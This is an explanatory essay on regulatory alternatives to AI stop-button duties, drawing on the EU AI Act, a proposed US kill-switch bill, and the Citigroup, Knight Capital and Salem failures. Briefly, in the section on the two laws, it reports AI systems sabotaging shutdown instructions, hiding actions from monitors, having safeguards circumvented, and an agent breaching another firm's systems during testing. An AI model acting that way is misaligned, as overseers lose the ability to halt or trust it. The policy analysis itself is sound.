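# Performance-based alternatives to stop-procedure mandates in AI regulation

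## Stop-button duties and the four proposed replacements

A stop-procedure mandate is a legal duty to ensure that a person or a public authority can halt an AI system. The European Union included one in its 2024 AI Act, and members of the US Congress proposed several in 2026 under names such as "kill switch" and "emergency button". The idea is popular because people expect a dangerous machine to have an off switch. The main objection is that some AI systems place orders, move money or change computer files faster than anyone can notice a mistake. A person who reaches the switch after the damage is done has only nominal control, meaning control that exists on paper but cannot change the outcome in time.

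Critics who press this objection propose four other legal designs. The law could limit what a system may do, require safeguards that act without waiting for a person, require testing before the system goes into use, or make a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Rules that set a required result and let the firm choose how to achieve it, rather than giving detailed commands, are commonly called performance-based regulation, but only some of the four fit that name. Most of these designs predate modern AI. Trading firms, nuclear plants and aircraft makers have worked under versions of them for decades, so the designs have a track record that AI law does not yet have.

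### Two laws, two kinds of stop

The European duty is in Article 14 of the AI Act, one of several requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. It applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The duty falls on the provider, the firm that places the system on the market. The provider can build the means of oversight into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all the abilities that the overseers must have.

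Paragraph 4(e) does not say how quickly the system must halt. A regulator could perhaps infer a speed from the article's general requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but that requirement gives no number. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a second gap, in how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to exercise it, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to put those measures in place. It does require them to monitor the system, suspend it when risks arise, and appoint competent people with the authority to act.

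The nearest counterpart in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would cover a system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring each company to keep the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

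The bill's separate emergency provisions let the Secretary order a company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

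The bill is not law. At the end of November 2026 it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. If that fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September, the Senate blocked a related bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut a system down, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

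Supporters of the duty to keep a shutdown capability include Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. He told Roll Call, in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), that no existing law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut down a malfunctioning system. This argument holds even if people react slowly, because stopping a system late is still better than discovering during an emergency that it can't be stopped. Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, objects to the duty for a different reason than critics who say humans are too slow. According to Giella, he thinks current systems can still be shut down and would prefer mandatory monitoring.

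The two parts of the American bill correspond to two kinds of stop that public debate tends to conflate. In the first, an operator halts a running system, ideally within seconds or minutes. In the second, a government orders a company to withdraw a model within hours, days or weeks. Article 14 concerns only the first kind.

A case from June 2026 shows how a government stop works. The US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call reported. The suspension temporarily kept people from using the models, which is a sensible aim when the danger lies in continued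 availability, but it could not have interrupted an attack already under way. The emergency power in the Kill Switch Act is similar, because it begins with a finding that an incident "has occurred". For deaths or economic damage, the order necessarily comes after the first harm, though for concealment or sabotage it might still come before.

The definition of an incident also excludes events inside "red-teaming or other structured testing", where people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. It is therefore doubtful that the bill would cover this breach, although lawyers could argue that the event left the test once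 the agent reached someone else's computers.

### The timing argument

The case against relying on an operator's stop comes down to an inequality. A stop prevents a harm only if

> time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time to harm

with both sides counted from the moment the fault begins. The left side is the intervention time. If it exceeds the right side, the stop cannot prevent that harm, however well the button works. Where harm builds up step by step, the stop can still limit the total, and the loss is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the intervention time.

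In this example with invented figures, a company uses an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, to buy supplies. A fault makes the agent buy unwanted items at 20 purchases a minute and $500 each. The employee in charge needs six minutes to notice, decide and stop the agent, which by then has made 120 purchases for $60,000. If the payment system instead refused anything beyond $5,000 in a run, the agent would reach that limit after ten purchases, which take 30 seconds.

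To do as well as the cap, the employee would have to complete the whole intervention in 30 seconds. If the agent were ten times faster, the loss would reach $600,000 in the six minutes the employee takes to stop it, while the cap would take effect after three seconds and still hold the loss to $5,000. Most of the case for limits over stop buttons is that the loss under a limit doesn't grow with the agent's speed.

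Even with the cap, ten bad purchases go through. The cap also blocks a sound order for $8,000 of laptops, because it limits the amount spent regardless of whether the purchase is wise. Somebody also had to choose the $5,000 figure beforehand, and a careless choice would protect nobody. The cap therefore moves human judgement earlier, when there is more time to think but less information about what will go wrong.

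Of the three terms on the left side, the time to notice is often the hardest to shorten. In 2018 a test car with automated driving killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but had not correctly classified her, and the person behind the wheel, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on a phone. An alert driver might have intervened in time. An essay in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, argues that people are poor at long periods of inactive supervision, so an operator's attention drifts when a system is right most of the time. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its operator slower to notice a failure.

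People can also be slow to notice a problem that develops gradually. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Anyone with access could have switched the agent off at any time, but no single sale looked like an emergency, so it was hard to see that the overall pattern called for a shutdown.

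Stop buttons can still work in many cases under the inequality. If a recruitment tool starts ranking candidates nonsensically and the employer sends rejections at the end of the week, six minutes is ample, provided someone checks the rankings first. The argument is strongest where actions take effect immediately, follow each other quickly, and cannot be undone.

### Why agents make stops harder, and who takes the blame

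AI agents tend to have all three of those properties, and Gardhouse and colleagues add further reasons to doubt the usual emergency tools. Agents can operate at a speed and scale no human can match, sometimes through many interacting sub-agents, and people have limited insight into how agents reach decisions. A kill switch, as these scholars define it, shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone must foresee and specify those events. An agent in unfamiliar situations will often fail in ways nobody listed. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier condition, needs a well-defined "safe state" to return to. A company may be able to restore a deleted file from a copy, but it cannot retrieve confidential information once strangers have read it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 14(4) naively assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and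 that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

These arguments rest on the nature of the tools, not on measurements of how long people take to stop agents in practice. The objection that triggers are hard to foresee also applies to automatic safeguards, which respond only to the signals their designers chose, whereas a person can press a stop button for a reason nobody wrote down in advance. Anyone who rejects kill switches on these grounds must therefore explain why an automatic replacement will do better. A spending cap partly meets this objection because it only has to count money and does not need to identify what went wrong, but a safeguard meant to detect "deceptive behaviour" has no such simple quantity to count.

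Close oversight also removes much of the benefit of agents for deployers, who buy them to avoid supervising every step. *AI AGENTS UNDER EU LAW* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written for firms that must comply, treats the independent execution of many steps as an oversight gap that any technical standard for Article 14 will have to address. It also argues that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

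A stop duty that cannot work may itself do harm by supplying someone to blame. Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law at Leiden University, studies officials who oversee AI in areas such as border control and tax. They may be formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, which she describes as setting the human up for failure, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) discusses a related term from the researcher M. C. Elish, the "moral crumple zone". The human absorbs the impact of a failure, as the front of a car does in a crash, and so shields the technology. The paper also cites Ben Green's finding that oversight policies can legitimize flawed government algorithms and protect vendors and agencies from accountability.

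Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), trace the problem to the text of Article 14. They read it as presuming almost superhuman overseers who monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. Fink thinks human oversight works when its purpose is clear beforehand and the task suits people. Humans are not good at checking an algorithm's output for accuracy, but they can hear out someone affected by a decision. She warns against using the overseer as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

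### The four replacements

The other safeguards are where the four designs come in, and the purchasing agent can illustrate each.

The first design sets an operating envelope, which limits the conditions a system may run in and the actions it may take. For the purchasing agent, this could be a list of approved suppliers and the $5,000 cap. A limit can be a hard block, which the user cannot override, or a soft block, a warning that the user can dismiss. Only a hard block holds when the user is inattentive or in a hurry.

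An automatic safeguard blocks, slows or halts a system without waiting for a human decision. It might freeze the agent's account when purchases suddenly triple, even though the total is still under the cap. The two designs overlap in practice, because a cap needs some mechanism to enforce it.

Testing before deployment is meant to find faults before a system is in use and might need to be stopped. European product law calls the formal version conformity assessment. The maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Strict liability applies after harm has occurred and makes a firm responsible without proof that it was careless. The hope is that the prospect of paying for harm will lead firms to choose good limits, safeguards and tests without being told to.

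| Design | What acts at the moment of danger | Whose judgement it carries out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop duty | A person, if in time | That person's, on the spot |
| Operating envelope | A limit | Whoever set the limit |
| Automatic safeguard | A detector and a cut-off | Whoever chose the trigger |
| Testing before deployment | Nothing beyond what the tested system contains | The testers and those who accepted the result |
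| Strict liability | Nothing; a court may act later | The firm's, when it decided what precautions to take |

The last two rows matter for the dispute over speed because neither a test certificate nor a lawsuit can interrupt a running system. Each can prevent harm only by influencing what the firm builds beforehand, so neither can replace a stop button unless it leads the firm to build one or to build a system that doesn't need one.

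### Rules about means, results and management

Lawmakers can write any safety rule in several ways. A rule about means prescribes a precaution, such as requiring the agent to contain a payment limiter of an approved type. A rule about results prescribes an outcome, such as requiring that the agent's errors cost its owner no more than $5,000 in a run, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule prescribes a process inside the firm, which must identify the ways its agent could overspend, plan for each of them, test the plan, keep records, and revise. Only the rule about results is strictly performance-based.

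By that measure, the four replacements fall into different categories. An operating envelope is a rule about means if the law lists permitted tools and conditions, and close to a rule about results if it states only a maximum loss. A duty to install an automatic safeguard prescribes means, as does a duty to install a stop button, but the law could add a required result to either, such as a maximum time to halt, which would bring it closer to a performance rule. A duty to test is management-based, while a required pass mark is a rule about results. Strict liability depends only on results and sets no standard in advance, so the firm pays for the harm it causes but decides for itself how to prevent it.

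R Street's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation* makes the plainest case for regulating results. The free-market think tank backs Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wanted lawmakers to avoid mandates that focus "on mechanisms instead of on outcomes". The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, put the principle as "Regulate performance, not process." The reasoning is partly practical. Regulators learn less than they hope from inspecting data sets and models, because explaining how a model works is harder than rule-writers assume. Inspection also gives officials many chances to delay a product on the basis of guesswork. R Street would rather rely on evidence of actual harm and on powers that agencies and courts already hold, such as the recall power used in February 2023 to make Tesla update its driving software in more than 300,000 cars.

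Of the four replacements, that argument supports recalls and lawsuits but counts against compulsory testing before release, which is a precautionary step. It is also little help where the first harm is the catastrophic one, since evidence of harm then arrives too late. Obernolte has since moved towards process duties. The FRONTIER Act, which he introduced in 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. All three obligations concern how a firm conducts itself.

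Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, reject both fixed means and fixed results as the main strategy for regulating AI. They argue that either kind of rule requires a regulator to know the right actions or outcomes in advance, and that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for this. Their example of a failed means rule is a ban on using race as a variable, since a model can still learn from postal codes that correlate with race. They see similar problems with rules about results, because the outputs of concern may be too numerous to list, hard to define, or impossible for an outsider to monitor. They prefer management-based rules, under which each firm writes its own plan and keeps it current, and regulators or outside auditors can examine it. They suggest that, in the case of the Arizona crash, outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at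 night.

Coglianese and Crum base their case on results in other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required factories to plan for prevention, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. Those results are encouraging, but inspectors in those industries can measure emissions and count the sick, and the effects of much of what AI does are harder to measure. They concede that success is never guaranteed. A risk plan can also become as nominal as a stop button if the firm writes it for the auditor and then ignores it. One advantage of their approach is that it calls for human vigilance during training, testing and later monitoring, so most of that vigilance does not depend on anyone's reflexes in the last few seconds.

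They also leave room for targeted limits. A performance test remains reasonable where a task is narrow and well defined. For example, a car's braking system should pass the standard braking test whether or not it contains AI. General-purpose models are harder to cover this way because no list of tests includes everything people ask of them. The purchasing agent falls between the two. A regulator can easily limit how much money the agent may lose, but would struggle to set a similar figure for every email the agent might send to a supplier.

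## Trading limits: Citigroup's $444 billion error in 2022

Brokers in the United States have had to put automatic limits on their trading systems since 2011, and European law requires such limits along with live monitoring and a kill switch. These rules test whether limits set in advance work where a stop button would come too late. Two expensive failures, at Citigroup in 2022 and at Knight Capital in 2012, show that such limits can fall short even when the law requires them.

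### What the rules require

The American rule is Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital threshold, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers, with limited exceptions, to keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control". Each broker must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule prescribes a type of safeguard but lets each firm choose the thresholds.

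The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires automatic limits that block orders before they leave the firm if their prices fall outside a set range, their values or volumes are unusually large, or the firm is sending too many messages. A throttle must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. While orders are going out, the trader and an independent risk team must monitor them, with alerts arriving within five seconds of an event. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It cannot undo a completed sale, so it helps only with orders that have passed the limits but not yet found a buyer.

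The regulation lets a firm send an order that one of its limits has blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. Before the order goes out, the risk team must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU.

The regulation does not use the terms "hard block" and "soft block", but supervisors now do. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, describes hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, and it does not count a limit as hard if the trader's own desk can override it. The briefing, which is not binding, also notes that the AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. The Act's stop-button duty therefore does not cover such trading, and firms that trade with AI are subject mainly to the older trading rules.

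FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers in the United States, was still finding basic faults in 2025. Its *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set unreasonable capital thresholds, exempted some types of order from their price checks, or relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked.

### Fourteen minutes on 2 May 2022

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's London trading arm, and their accounts agree closely. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, each published a *Final Notice* (2024).

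Britain had a public holiday on 2 May, but many continental exchanges were open. A client asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index, and a trader tried to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have built the list of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended value.

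One figure on the screen, normally the number of units multiplied by the index price, should have exposed the mistake. That morning the price feed was down, and the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a warning box opened with 711 messages, 65 about hard blocks and 646 about soft blocks. It displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading every message would have meant going through 40 screens. One message near the bottom was about a soft block with a $100 million threshold for the basket's total value, or "Wave notional". Without the price feed, it read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. A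 second box then correctly showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The orders began to reach Citigroup's trading algorithm at 08:56:40. The algorithm split each one into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, in proportion to the stock's usual trading volume. Within six seconds the system generated 284 alerts, one for each order it accepted, because every order exceeded $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave. At 08:48 it had handed over to a desk that mainly served outside clients, and that desk did not escalate the alerts.

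Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's orders, but not that the orders caused it. The covering desk did not initially connect the fall with a Citigroup order. It called other desks in the firm and checked the newswires to find out why the market was falling.

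At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion but saw a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. A separate monitoring team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, received no answer, and followed up four hours later.

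Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### What each layer stopped

| Layer | Effect | Value | Share of the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | Cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion | 56% |
| Soft blocks | None; the trader overrode them | $0 | 0% |
| Checks on entry to the algorithm | Rejected 7 orders | $7 billion | 1.6% |
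| Automatic suspensions during trading | Halted 242 orders | $163 billion | 37% |
| Cancellation by the trader | Ended the other 42 orders | Up to $24.6 billion | 5.5% |
| Shares actually sold | – | $1.4 billion | 0.3% |

The figures are rounded, and the shares sold came from almost all of the 284 orders, including many that the system later suspended. Even so, controls that needed no human decision held back about $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, which is good evidence for automatic safeguards. But the percentage makes Citigroup's controls look better than they were, because the basket was so large. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended trade.

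Some of the protection was also accidental. The seven rejected orders failed because of missing data and because some markets were closed for the holiday.

The hard blocks stopped any order for a single stock worth more than $2 billion or involving more than 200 million shares. The $444 billion basket held 349 stocks, an average of about $1.3 billion each, so most of it fit under the value limit. Both regulators criticised that limit as too high. Its weakness is easy to miss because $2 billion looks strict for a single stock, but a basket of 349 stocks could total $698 billion without any order exceeding it.

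Most of the suspension alerts during trading concerned the rate at which the algorithm was sending messages. Another control halted sales of a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. It suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, because it required a move of 15%. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since, so the control was still using a threshold set two years earlier for different conditions. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

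The soft blocks did not prevent the error. The trader was careless, but the firm had reason to know that people dismissed these warnings. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody checked whether traders were overriding soft blocks appropriately. In November 2020 another trader on the same desk had closed a limit warning and sent a basket with the wrong price limits, then told the firm that traders often received the warning. Dismissing 646 warnings with a single button takes very little effort or thought. ESMA now recommends that firms make traders take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Doing so on 2 May might have exposed the mistake, since the trader would have had to look at the two fields again.

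### The limit that New York had

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by May 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk used the same order system without this block. The erroneous basket was 111 times the New York limit, so the block would have cancelled every order at 08:56, before any reached the algorithm. The trader would have had to find the typing error before selling anything.

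Such a block would also have needed to work without the price feed. London's soft block on total value triggered that morning even though it could not display a figure, which suggests that a hard block would have triggered too. The regulators have no doubt that a hard block would have stopped the basket. However, a firm could build a limit that lets orders through when data are missing, which would not have helped on 2 May.

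A $4 billion limit would still allow an error almost 70 times the size of the intended trade. If the trader had mistakenly created a $3 billion basket, the New York block would not have stopped it, and sales could have exceeded the $1.4 billion that Citigroup actually sold. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes but also block real trades on a desk that handles client positions of more than $1 billion. The basket limit is therefore best seen as protection against absurdly large errors, with smaller ones left to other controls.

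The FCA found that one of those other controls would have blocked every order in the basket if Citigroup had applied it to orders going through the algorithm. The control was a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, which Citigroup used for orders going straight to an exchange. This kind of limit adjusts to each stock, so an order that is too large for a small company's shares can be acceptable for a big company's.

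The firm fixed these gaps within eleven days of the loss. It cut the limit on individual orders to $250 million on 5 May and returned the price control to 5% the next day. By 13 May it had added the volume limit and the basket limit, which London had lacked for nine years.

### Whether slicing bought useful time

The algorithm sold in small pieces to follow the day's trading, not to catch mistakes, but the slower sales also lengthened the time to harm and gave the trader a chance to intervene.

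If the algorithm had sold at an even pace until 16:30 London time, when most large continental exchanges close, it would have sold about 3% of its orders in the 13 minutes and 50 seconds before the cancellation. That is $5.8 billion of the $189 billion it accepted, or about $750 million if it had been working only on the $24.6 billion that no control suspended. The actual figure of $1.4 billion lies between the two, as one would expect if the suspensions took effect during the sales. These estimates are rough because trading volume varies through the day, but they suggest that slicing kept the early sales to a few billion dollars and that the suspensions reduced them further.

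Without slicing, the algorithm could have sent all $189 billion within seconds, before anyone could cancel it. The exchanges might have refused some of it, but that protection would also have come from automatic limits. In 2018, for example, one European exchange rejected a Citigroup order because it exceeded a €20 million limit.

Slicing therefore made the cancellation useful to Citigroup, because up to $24.6 billion of orders were still live when the trader stopped them. The cancellation did much less for everyone else in the market, because the 4% fall came within five minutes, before the trader had noticed anything.

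Noticing the error took about ten of the fourteen minutes, while finding its source and cancelling the orders took only three and a half. The alerts were available within six seconds, so the delay came from the people and software that were supposed to act on them. Citigroup sold about $100 million a minute on average. If the covering desk had recognised the alerts at once and still taken three and a half minutes to cancel, the sales might have stopped at about $350 million. The saving would probably have been smaller, because the sales were likely fastest at the start, before the suspensions. The separate monitoring team could not have helped much, since its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts.

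Slicing an order can also hide a mistake. Other traders could not see how much Citigroup was trying to sell, and a small piece of a huge order can look ordinary. ESMA therefore considers checking only the pieces insufficient. The firm must also apply its limits to the original order and check the running total, in case a faulty program keeps sending pieces after the order is complete.

### Knight Capital and the limit that stopped nothing

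A faulty program of that kind had nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, ten years earlier. Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once activated it. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting the function.

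On the morning of 1 August, the server received 212 customer orders and began sending trades for them without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, nearly ten times Citigroup's loss.

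Knight had a limit that could have prevented most of this. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a cap of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected cap would have taken effect in about one second. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, produced no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

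Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions when the market opened, much sooner than the trader at Citigroup noticed the erroneous basket, but they struggled to work out what to do. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

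A usable stop button would have helped Knight a great deal. At an average loss of about $10 million a minute, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the damage to something like $50 million. The staff could have done this without understanding the fault, but they needed the authority to disconnect first and investigate later. The later European rule requires a kill function and a policy on its use. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after too many repetitions, which would address Knight's fault more directly.

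### When a required safeguard is badly built

The American rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight failed, and Knight believed it complied. Before the rule took effect, staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required certification that the controls themselves complied. On the morning of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

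Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule. The trading loss was far larger and pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight had a strong financial reason to connect its cap to its trading system but had not done so. Evidently, firms that will bear the cost of a failure do not always build good safeguards.

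The PRA had also raised concerns about Citigroup's controls in 2018 and in each of the following three years. In May 2021, a fault made one of the firm's systems send orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. An exchange spotted the problem, and Citigroup had generated more than a million orders by the time its staff cancelled the source. Staff had earlier switched off a redundant check, and a software bug had disabled the control against duplicate orders. Citigroup's own monitoring did not detect the problem because disabled controls do not produce alerts. The PRA also found that the firm tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, which could have revealed such gaps.

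Limits can also weaken when the people they restrain can change them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup changed the maximum values in one price-quoting system 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Of those changes, 31 were increases. ESMA's briefing says firms should involve their risk and compliance staff in any change to a hard block, and traders must not get around one by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

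More precise rules solve only part of the problem. The European regulation requires a maximum value for each order, and a $2 billion cap meets that requirement. To penalise Citigroup, the British regulators relied on broader duties to have "appropriate" limits and "effective" systems. The specific requirement gives firms a reason to set limits, and the broad standard lets regulators object if those limits are bad. Regulators had criticised Citigroup's controls under that standard for years, but the London desk added a basket limit only after the error. ESMA's new guidance on original orders would not necessarily have led to a basket limit, because Citigroup's system treated each stock in the basket as a separate original order. The regulation also requires firms to block orders that threaten their own risk thresholds, and to apply such controls to a trader, a desk or the whole firm "where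 appropriate", but this again leaves the choice largely to the firm.

Enforcement cases may make trading limits look worse than they are, since a typing error that a hard block cancels rarely becomes public. ESMA's 2024 review of trading firms found that most had built limits into their trading, although practices differed and were "not always robust". CMS's *FCA* (2026), a law firm's note on the British regulator's review of a sample of trading firms, reports similar findings. Most of those firms understood their obligations, but how fully they met them varied considerably, even after allowing for differences in size and business.

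## Automatic shutdown: the Salem reactor failures of 1983

Nuclear regulators adopted automatic safeguards long before trading regulators did. American law requires a reactor to be able to shut itself down without an operator, because some faults can endanger the reactor within a minute or two. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, this safeguard failed twice in February 1983. Both times the operators shut the reactor down by hand, so Salem is also an example of a manual stop working after an automatic one had failed.

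### How a reactor shuts itself down

Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a reactor like Salem's, electrically powered mechanisms hold the rods above the core, and the rods drop into it if the mechanisms lose power. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a trip or a scram.

The protection system determines when to cut the power. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure and the water level in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Each quantity has a set point, the limit of safe operation that engineers choose in advance. Several sensors measure each quantity, and the system typically cuts the power only if a minimum number of their readings, such as two out of three, pass the set point. One faulty sensor therefore can neither cause a needless shutdown nor prevent a necessary one.

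Salem had two trip breakers, which are large switches, in series on the power supply to the rods. Opening either one would drop the rods, and each breaker had two devices that could open it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis of the failures, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The undervoltage device opened the breaker when the device lost power, and the shunt coil opened it when the coil received power. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices, while the operators' manual switch operated both types of device.

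General Design Criterion 20, in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), requires a reactor's protection system to act automatically to keep the fuel within its design limits during foreseeable disturbances. The system must also detect accidents and start the equipment that deals with them. The criterion therefore specifies a result, but it also prescribes one feature of the means by requiring the system to work without operator action.

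### Two failures in four days

On 22 February, Salem Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when part of its electrical supply failed. Many alarms sounded, some equipment and indicators stopped working, and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the situation before the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. According to the NRC staff's account to the commissioners, *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), the operator at the switch accidentally pulled its handle off and had to put it back before tripping the reactor.

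About three seconds before the operators manually tripped the reactor, the protection system had sent its own signal to the breakers, and neither had opened. Nobody noticed, because the manual trip shut the reactor down at almost the same moment. Frahm (1983), in *Licensee Event Report*, explained to the NRC that the utility's investigation had concentrated on why the operators needed to shut the reactor down. The utility had no formal procedure for reviewing a shutdown. Its staff missed the evidence of the breaker failure in the computer's printed record of events, and the plant restarted with the same breakers.

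On 25 February the reactor was at 12% power when the water level again fell to the set point. Both breakers stayed closed until the operators tripped the reactor 25 seconds later. Alarms and status lights had shown that the system was calling for a shutdown, but the operators "neither understood nor trusted" them, in Dircks's words. They tripped the reactor on their own assessment of the plant and did not realise for about 30 minutes that the protection system had failed. Their distrust had some basis, since later tests showed that a signal lasting less than ten milliseconds could set off the alarm without tripping the reactor. In its report, in the NRC's files, the utility nevertheless described the failure as "promptly identified".

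The NRC warned other plants the same day in *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), but it could not yet say whether the operators or the automatic system had shut the reactor down on 22 February. The utility found the answer a day later, when questions from NRC inspectors led it to reread the printout.

### Why both breakers stuck

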